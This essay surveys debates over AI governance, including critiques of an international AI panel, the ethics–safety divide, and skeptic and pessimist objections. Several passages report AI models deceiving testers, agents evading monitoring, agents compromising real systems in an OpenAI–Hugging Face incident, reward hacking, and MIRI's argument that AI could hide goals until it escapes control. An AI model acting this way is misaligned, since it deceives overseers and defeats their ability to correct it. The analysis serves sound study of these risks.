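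Tucker and colleagues also ask how independent the Panel is of governments and industry. Governments appointed its members, who publish in time for a meeting of governments. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments could filter the findings, as they can with the IPCC's summary, or whether the Panel chose its own agenda.

The Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The Panel gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of each member's interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they point out that other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports,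 and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence.

Another objection is that the Panel's members warn about developers testing their own systems, but rely on evidence from developers and people close to them for claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues give the example of the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. This is not the best example, since the estimate comes from METR, which is not a developer. But the general point is sound, and the Panel could borrow a simple remedy from Bengio's 2024 report. The report's reference list puts an asterisk next to every work that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies.

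The critics' argument about regulation is weaker. They argue that the Panel dwells on the inadequacy of existing rules instead of building on those already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI, and that this could push governments towards reckless measures. They cite a US directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. That directive might be an example of a reckless measure, but it came before the Panel's report, so it isn't evidence that the Panel encourages such measures.

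They end with five proposals. The first three are for the Panel, and the last two are for member states and the UN Secretariat.

| Proposal | What it would involve | What the Panel already had |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a method | Explain how members weigh evidence, choose priorities, treat minority views and decide what counts as consensus | A spoken account by the co-chairs, with no exact threshold |
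| Open up the deliberations | Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence received and replies to expert feedback | Confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents |
| Show disagreement | Set out competing views with the basis for each, and use calibrated terms for uncertainty | A list of evidence gaps, and a right to dissent at sign-off that nobody used |
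| Manage interests and funding | Publish members' declarations and donors' amounts and conditions, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must step aside | Compulsory disclosure by members, and a list of donors |
| Separate the Panel from its backers | Pool donations so that no country pays for a particular output, and keep the scientific work apart from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate | An assurance that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work |

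The Panel does not appear to have published a reply, but earlier statements answer some of the critics' points. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Ressa told the General Assembly that these disclosures were ongoing. Outsiders cannot check these safeguards, which is what the critics want to change.

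Bengio said the members chose the themes of the seven working groups themselves, but they also write in their report that they are ready to take on new tasks set by member states.

The members describe some scientific disputes, such as why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much, so "smoothed" is a little harsh. But they treat these disputes as gaps in the evidence and never say whether they disagreed among themselves.

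Tucker and Dignum had already advised the UN on how to set up the Panel, in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, disclosed that it too had received money from the Omidyar Network. Governments that support the Panel had raised similar concerns before the critique appeared. At the June briefing, the EU asked how the report would reflect scientific disagreements, and Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology.

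Publishing the method and the declarations would do the Panel little harm. The case for opening up the deliberations is less clear, because some members come from countries where contradicting the government in public is risky, and they may speak less freely if their words are recorded publicly. Summaries that give the arguments without naming the speakers would avoid most of that problem.

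## Can those worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe agree?

They can often agree on a particular rule, but seldom on the reason for it or on which problem comes first. The two groups are usually called AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics study harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about policing, loans and housing, and ask who should be held responsible. Researchers in AI safety study whether people can keep control of more capable systems, and many of them fear that losing control could cause human extinction.

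Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how differently the two groups explain a harmful system. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame old inequalities that the system has absorbed and spread, and ask whose interests the objective served.

### The quarrel of 2023

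The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the quarrel public. It combined both groups' worries, asking whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda and take our jobs, and whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us. It called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. It also asked for watermarks on AI-generated content, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed it.

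The research they cited included "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned that language models string together plausible text without understanding it. Its authors objected within days. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

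Timnit Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, which published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement argues that the harms are real and present, and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It therefore calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had said what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation. The organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market. That may have reassured people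 who feared a wider ban, but it did not answer Mitchell's point about priorities.

The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, it was meant to help people voice concern about the most severe risks. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though Meta's leaders did not. The statement does not mention present harms, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the harm that people already feel.

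Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna were not persuaded. In Scientific American, they argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care.

### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

Part of the charge is that money, talent and officials' time spent on a speculative disaster cannot be used to help people whom AI harms today, many of them from marginalised groups. A parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill, for example, may have to choose between licensing the most advanced models and giving rejected tenants a right to an explanation.

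Another part of the disagreement is about blame. If people see the main danger as a machine that may one day act on its own, they give less scrutiny to the company selling a faulty face recognition system this year, and its executives can sign a statement about extinction without changing the product.

Safety advocates usually answer that society can deal with both. In a statement to the US Senate, Okezue Bell called the conflict a "false choice" and argued that solving problems such as biased predictive policing will "invariably" help make AI serve human values. "Invariably" is too strong. A regulator may learn how to audit companies by correcting a program that sends too many police to poor districts, but would learn little about whether a more capable model is deceiving its testers.

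A better reply is that extinction would be permanent, whereas a government can still fix an unfair benefits system after it has seriously harmed people. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely extinction is, which the two sides dispute.

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, but it doesn't show how a minister or a research funder with a fixed budget would react.

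Safety researchers, for their part, complain that engineers can find it hard to turn a demand for justice or inclusion into a change to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is often true, but it has also been hard to turn "keep superintelligence under control" into engineering.

Some groups now take a middle position. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, explains its view in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as the sole focus, and thinks the movements behind that focus get too large a share of resources.

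### How separate are the two communities?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among researchers with more than one paper, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

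The overall figure of 83.1% leaves out everyone who had published on both safety and ethics, and they made up 51% of the authors in the network. Within safety, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety specialists, and within ethics the share was 68.2%. A few matching keywords were enough for someone to be counted as publishing on both subjects, but the 51% still suggests a large group in the middle, between two camps that rarely work together. If the specialists had chosen their co-authors at random, roughly half of their collaborations would have stayed within one camp, so 83% is still a strong preference.

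Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the camps are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. This evidence is weaker, because the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration is probably normal for a network of this shape.

Safety research has not crowded ethics out of these conferences, where the two fields produced almost the same number of papers. The charge of distraction may be more accurate for funding or political attention, which the study did not cover.

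### Agreeing for different reasons

People who disagree this deeply can still support the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the underlying principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of endangered species. One person can vote to protect an obscure plant because they think we have duties to nature, another because they want stable ecosystems, and another because they hope the plant will yield a medicine.

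Agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite direction, when people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators rely on this when they tell an agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave others to work out what that means.

Sunstein is more interested in agreement on particular results than on abstract principles, because judges have to decide cases quickly alongside colleagues whose philosophy they may reject. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he proposes settling disputes about abstractions by moving to something more specific. By that standard, the extinction statement is the less useful kind of agreement, because its signatories agree on the principle that the risk should be a global priority but have not said what anyone should do about it.

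Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy two years before the quarrel over the pause letter. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their examples are norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on tools for manipulating people's beliefs. One supporter of such limits may be worried about companies that profile their customers today, and another about a future regime using these tools to lock in its values permanently.

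Some researchers think policymakers listen more to experts who present a united front. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences focused on a few concrete goals they agreed on, and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence. A few historical cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes, but the argument is plausible.

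### A worked case: mandatory incident reporting

Incident reporting fits Stix and Maas's proposal well, though they do not discuss it. A law might require companies to tell a regulator within 15 days when an AI system seriously harms someone or gets around its safety controls. Two people could support this law without sharing a view of the future. One is thinking of a man whom the police arrested because a face recognition system misidentified him. She wants a record of the error so that he can find out what happened and the company has to answer for it. The other wants to hear about agents that evade their monitoring in tests, before a more capable one does it outside the laboratory.

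Their reasons start to matter again when they write the details.

| Detail | Someone worried about present harms may want | Someone worried about catastrophe may want | A rule both might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company whose AI affects people's rights, however simple the software | Developers of the most capable models | Both, with a shorter form for small companies |
| What they report | Harm to actual people | Near misses as well, including those in testing | A separate list of triggers for each |
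| Who reads it | The public, so that victims can sue | Only the regulator, if the details would help attackers | A public summary and a confidential annex |
| What follows | Compensation and penalties | A frank account of the cause, even if that means leniency | Penalties for the harm, but none for admitting a near miss |

The right-hand column follows Sunstein's approach, since each dispute gets a more specific rule instead of a debate about which harms matter most. These rules make the law longer and more complicated. A statement that "companies should report serious incidents" would attract more signatures but change much less. Stix and Maas warn about this outcome, in which a vague principle hides the disagreement without producing a policy.

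They also warn that such agreements can break down easily. If the regulator received thousands of reports of discrimination over five years and hardly any of agents evading control, some companies would ask to drop the second list. The supporters might then discover they had never agreed on what would justify keeping it. Agreeing too early can also end a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy.

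### Joint texts since 2023

Some people were already trying to bring the two groups together in 2023. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposed three US policies meant to address both present and future harms.

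The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines went further in combining the two agendas. Its roughly 200 original signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of possible lines included mass surveillance and AI that passes itself off as human, as well as AI that copies itself. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments. As of early December 2026, governments had shown no sign of meeting the deadline.

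In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute also published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks. The statement has over 134,000 signatures. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. They agree that the ban should stay until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely.

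The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed. If consensus required nine in ten researchers to agree, a small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely, but if it required only a bare majority, governments could lift the ban while nearly half of the experts still thought the project unsafe. The statement also offers little to someone whose main concern is a biased algorithm, because companies could comply with it fully and still sell that algorithm.

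A smaller group tried to write down exactly where its members disagreed. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years and may end up killing everyone. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's changes to the world would take decades. They had earlier criticized the pause letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, accepting that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems, but not in the form the letter described.

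That November, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote an article in Asterisk magazine with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions on its own, and that transparency, audits and reporting are worthwhile. They also agreed that a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

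Some of their agreement was conditional. They wrote that AI will remain a normal technology until it becomes far more general and capable than today's, and that if such AI did arrive soon, it would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about whether it would. Making the agreement conditional reduces the brittleness that worried Stix and Maas, because both sides know in advance which development would end it. But five people who already enjoy debating each other can reach such an agreement more easily than 200 can, and none of the five speaks for the researchers who study discrimination.

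### The 2026 statement on Anthropic

The coalition with the widest range of opinion so far formed to criticise a company. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

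The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on algorithmic bias; Émile Torres, a critic of the philosophy behind much safety research; and Stephen Casper, who helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatures.

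The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, gave differing accounts of its role in the coalition. The centre said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that the centre had led it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the centre's statement on extinction three years earlier.

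Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming regardless of what the company does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The signatories see that argument as part of the problem, because any company could use it to justify developing AI faster. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

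The wording is broad enough for such different people to sign. One accusation is that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that covers two complaints. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company tried to weaken AI safety bills, as Constantin reports. Advocates of open-source AI more often complain that large developers want rules too expensive for small rivals to follow. Stricter laws would address the first complaint, and looser laws the second.

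This is close to Sunstein's agreement on a particular result, since the signatories reached the same conclusion for many reasons. But courts usually also order what should be done, and the signatories did not propose a course of action. If Anthropic stopped work, Soares would want its rivals to stop too, while Verdon would presumably want them to speed up.

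## What do risk skeptics and pessimists object to?

Risk skeptics, who think catastrophic AI risk is overstated or too speculative to guide policy, object that the consensus documents give too much weight to disasters that may never happen. Pessimists think catastrophe is likely on the present course and that the usual safety measures will not prevent it, so they object that the documents make a likely disaster sound like a subject for further study. Most of their arguments are about AI policy in general, but they apply to the consensus documents as well.

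### Why skeptics doubt the catastrophe

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could in principle determine whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, because its likelihood depends on how the future unfolds and more measurements probably wouldn't settle it.

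Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, because organisations try a technology in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they see this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

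The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident poses a problem for this argument because the agents compromised real systems during training and testing, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Trying a system in minor roles protects people only if developers can contain the trial. But people stopped the agents, which fits the skeptics' view that ordinary defences still work.

LeCun does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). French Tech Journal's *"LLM-pilled"* reports that he calls language models useful but says there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. If he is right, the systems that most of the documents describe will never become the ones pessimists fear.

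### Do the panels select for concern?

A panel's conclusions can depend heavily on who is invited. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, safety researchers answered very differently from other academics and people in industry. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

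| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers disagree strongly with the first statement, while the other two groups lean slightly towards agreeing, so a panel's answer would depend on how many of each it had. All three groups agree with the last statement. The claim by Bengio and colleagues that some experts think loss of control merits attention is closer to the last statement, so a less worried panel could probably have accepted it too. A panel's answer on whether the risk is overstated would depend much more on who was on it.

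These figures are rough. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and only 10% of the people Field invited replied.

Bengio answered the charge that the panel is unrepresentative when he described the 2024 interim edition, saying that its 26 senior advisers had a wide diversity of views. Narayanan and Kapoor have worked on both full editions of the Report. Two skeptics among so many contributors do not make the panel representative, but they had the chance to correct mistakes about their own position. They also recommend reducing uncertainty through evidence syntheses and joint research by people with opposing worldviews. The Report is an evidence synthesis, so they presumably object less to the format than to how others use it.

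### Putting speculative risks next to documented ones

Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control in the same chapter as fraud and fake sexual images, and under the same headings. Loss of control gets eight pages, more than any other risk in the chapter. AI-generated content and criminal activity, which has already harmed many people, gets five. Someone who read only the contents page would not learn that only the second has happened.

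In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues call the loss of control scenarios "hypothesised" and explain how thin the evidence is, so skeptics can fairly object to how prominent the scenarios are, but not to how they are labelled. The chapter is long partly because Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on subjects where scientific understanding is weakest, and a disputed risk takes longer to explain than a familiar one.

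Bengio also thinks the skeptics' description is out of date. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could not be in "total denial" about the risks now that evidence was appearing. That is a good reply to anyone who says there is no evidence at all, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that models sometimes deceive but dispute that this is likely to end in catastrophe.

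### Is disagreement a reason to act?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they see disagreement among experts as a reason to avoid restrictions.

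Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers "must prepare" for loss of control even though nobody knows how likely it is, what form it would take or when it might happen. "Must" is a strong word in a document that makes no recommendations, and a skeptic could ask why governments have to prepare for something that may be impossible. But the preparation they describe is modest. It includes supporting better evaluations and deciding *whether* to have rules about what AI systems can access. They also warn that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits.

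Bengio is more direct when he writes only for himself. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers several of the skeptics' objections. One is that worrying about AI resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. He replies that the chance is not tiny, since researchers in a large survey gave a median estimate of 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the 5% only summarizes guesses. In the Report, Bengio and colleagues cite such surveys only to show that experts disagree.

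Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment speculative because research could resolve whether the risk is real, but they also expect differences in worldview to persist because evidence is unlikely to settle them. Both could be true if people interpret the same results differently. In that case, the skeptics' approach of waiting for better evidence before restricting anything might mean waiting indefinitely.

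### Resilience instead of restriction

Skeptics would rather make society better at withstanding harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a persuasive email to steal someone's password. A request for such an email often looks the same whether it is for marketing or theft, so training an AI model to refuse would block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

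They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. It could also leave everyone dependent on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread easily because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could do similar damage.

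Their resilience measures fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building up expertise, transparency and research funding
- early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and other defences that help whatever AI becomes
- open models, more competition and a greater variety of regulators

They hope that people with very different beliefs can agree on the first three. They admit that the last could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

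Kapoor and Narayanan make further concessions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help for a short time. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. They think this is because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies.

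Casper and Mindermann brought the Singapore Consensus closer to the skeptics in 2026 by giving societal resilience its own area, but they kept the other safeguards. The Singapore contributors still want research on making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and on stopping users from retraining open models for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list both as examples of nonproliferation. A skeptic could welcome the new area and still object to much of the rest.

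There is also little evidence yet that resilience works well enough to replace restrictions. Bengio and colleagues found few studies of how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often helps them more than it helps attackers. Cybersecurity offers some support, since defenders have made good use of automated tools for finding software flaws that have been available to everyone for years. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A new vaccine also usually takes much longer to deliver than a software fix, which a company can send out overnight.

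### Why pessimists want a halt

Pessimists think resilience would be useless against the disaster they expect. According to MIRI (2026), if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals themselves. They train the system and get whatever goals the training produces, which nobody can yet reliably check.
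2. A system much more capable than people could hide unwanted goals until it was able to act on them.
3. By then nobody could correct it, so developers would have to succeed on the first attempt.
4. Who builds the system makes no difference, because nobody knows how to control it.

If all four steps are right, a careful company is nearly as dangerous as a careless one, and the only safe policy is for everyone to stop. The first step is the least controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with the third, because they expect people to keep control by giving AI systems more responsibility only as those systems prove reliable.

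MIRI's campaign for a global halt began with a change of strategy in 2024, according to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used for training, tracked AI chips and banned some research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

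An obvious objection is that countries would cheat, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team has published a separate reply about secret projects. Narayanan and Kapoor object that inspectors would have more and more to watch as training got cheaper. The ban on research is meant to slow that drop in cost, but it would also give governments control over what scientists can study, which the skeptics consider a serious harm in itself.

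People who fear catastrophe disagree about the remedy. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims for 20 years without superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", supports a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies would keep building more capable AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Bengio told Fortune that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to fix the problem. He is now more optimistic because he thinks he has found a technical approach that could work, though a committed pessimist would doubt it.

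### Does measured language understate the danger?

In 2023, Yudkowsky refused to sign even a much blunter text, the letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

The wording of the 2026 Report gives pessimists some support. Bengio and colleagues write in the main text that some experts consider human extinction plausible, but their executive summary defines loss of control without mentioning extinction. A minister who read only the summary would learn that AI systems might operate outside anyone's control and that current systems cannot yet do this, but not that some experts think the outcome could be that everyone dies.

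The drafters' best reply is that they were describing a divided field. They write in their conclusion that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become, so they could not present MIRI's view as settled. This is a good reason not to call catastrophe likely, but it does not explain why they left extinction out of the summary, since they could have attributed the view to some experts there too.

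### Do research agendas assume too much time?

The Singapore contributors set priorities but no deadlines, and a pessimist would worry that the research will come too late. Suppose, using invented figures, that scientists need ten years to learn how to check an AI system's goals and companies need four to build one that can defeat human control. Doubling the research budget might cut the ten years to seven, which would still be too slow, so a pessimist would rather slow the companies down. The contributors' own forecast of disruptive cyberattacks within months makes this concern more reasonable.

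Their choice of subjects is open to a similar complaint. Only one of their seven policy areas covers loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development, and the others include child safety and consumer protection. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone would give that one area a larger share of the money.

But a halt would also require research. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is safe, and researchers would have to work out when that is. Governments would also need ways to check that other countries were complying, and Casper and Mindermann list chip-based mechanisms for proving compliance among the priorities that matter in every area. Pessimists therefore have good reason to want much of this research done, and they disagree with the agenda mainly about whether companies should keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

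### Do agreed priorities make scaling look responsible?

Scaling means building more capable AI, largely by using more computing power and data, and the Singapore texts treat it as a given. Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation" while avoiding a backlash, and the 2026 contributors kept the phrase. Both groups called for more investment so that safety research could keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI's capabilities, but neither asked whether that growth should continue.

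The drafters can answer that policy was outside their scope and that they never called the research sufficient. In 2025, they stressed that technical solutions were "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. The 2026 contributors wrote that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. People from ControlAI contributed in both years, so some of those who want to stop superintelligence evidently thought taking part was worthwhile.

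These replies show that the contributors did not call continued scaling safe, but they do not show how companies use the agenda. If a company cited the Singapore Consensus to defend a larger training run, that would be good evidence for the pessimists' complaint. Citing it to justify a delay would be evidence against the complaint.

### If both sides complain, is the text balanced?

Skeptics and pessimists would both complain about a document that fell between their views, even if it was badly wrong, so complaints from both sides don't show that a document is about right.

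Skeptics and pessimists can also both be right, because their complaints can concern separate problems. The 2026 Report may spend too many pages on loss of control, as a skeptic would say, and also leave the worst outcome out of its summary, as a pessimist would say.

The midpoint between two views is not more likely to be true just because it is the midpoint. If one astronomer is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth and another is sure it will miss, one of them is right, and there is no outcome in between. The midpoint is also hard to define, because it depends on the type of average used. In the forecasting experiment on AI risk, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which differs from both estimates by the same factor, is about 1.5%.

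The midpoint also depends on which two people are chosen as the extremes. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of catastrophe, with LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Their ordinary average is about 50%, so changing the pair moves the "balanced" estimate from 10% to 50% without any new evidence about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise on policy is unlikely to work when the two views of AI call for opposite measures. For example, a government might reject both open development and a halt, and instead license a few companies to keep building more capable AI. The table shows how each policy might turn out if one side's account of the danger is correct.

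| Policy | If Narayanan and Kapoor are right | If MIRI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Open models and more resilience | Many people benefit, and no company controls the technology | Somebody builds a system that nobody can control |
| Licences for a few companies, which keep scaling | Power is concentrated, and one flaw can affect everyone | A licensed company builds a system that nobody can control |
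| Global halt | People lose the benefits of better AI, and governments gain control over research | Scientists have time to make AI safe |

The licence is the only one of the three proposals that both skeptics and pessimists object to. A pessimist might still prefer it to open development, because governments could stop five companies more easily than 500. But that argument supports licences as preparation for a halt, and a skeptic would oppose them for the same reason.

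Compromise works better when the thing in dispute can be divided. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is healthy in research funding, where a government can pay for studies of both how criminals use AI today and whether future systems will deceive their developers. Research can still produce useful results on half the budget, but a halt that covers half the world's leading developers may only change who builds the dangerous system.

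## How well did the research priorities of 2015 and 2016 hold up?

The early agendas held up better on problems than on solutions. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, was mostly a theoretical worry in 2016 and now occurs in nearly every leading model. Most of the remedies researchers suggested then have worked only partly or have not gone beyond toy experiments. The agendas also contained little about language models, which most of the field now studies.

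### The 2015 letter and its grants

The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI among the first 70 or so signatories. The letter now has 11,251 signatures. Signatories had only to agree that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effects would probably grow, and that researchers should study how to get the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls.

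The details were in a paper with the same title, first published in 2015, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016). They divided the computer science into four areas:

- Verification asks whether the developers built the system right, ideally with a mathematical proof that it meets its requirements.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could meet that requirement by dumping its dirt and picking it up again.
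- Security asks whether outsiders can manipulate the system.
- Control asks whether people can still fix the system once it is running.

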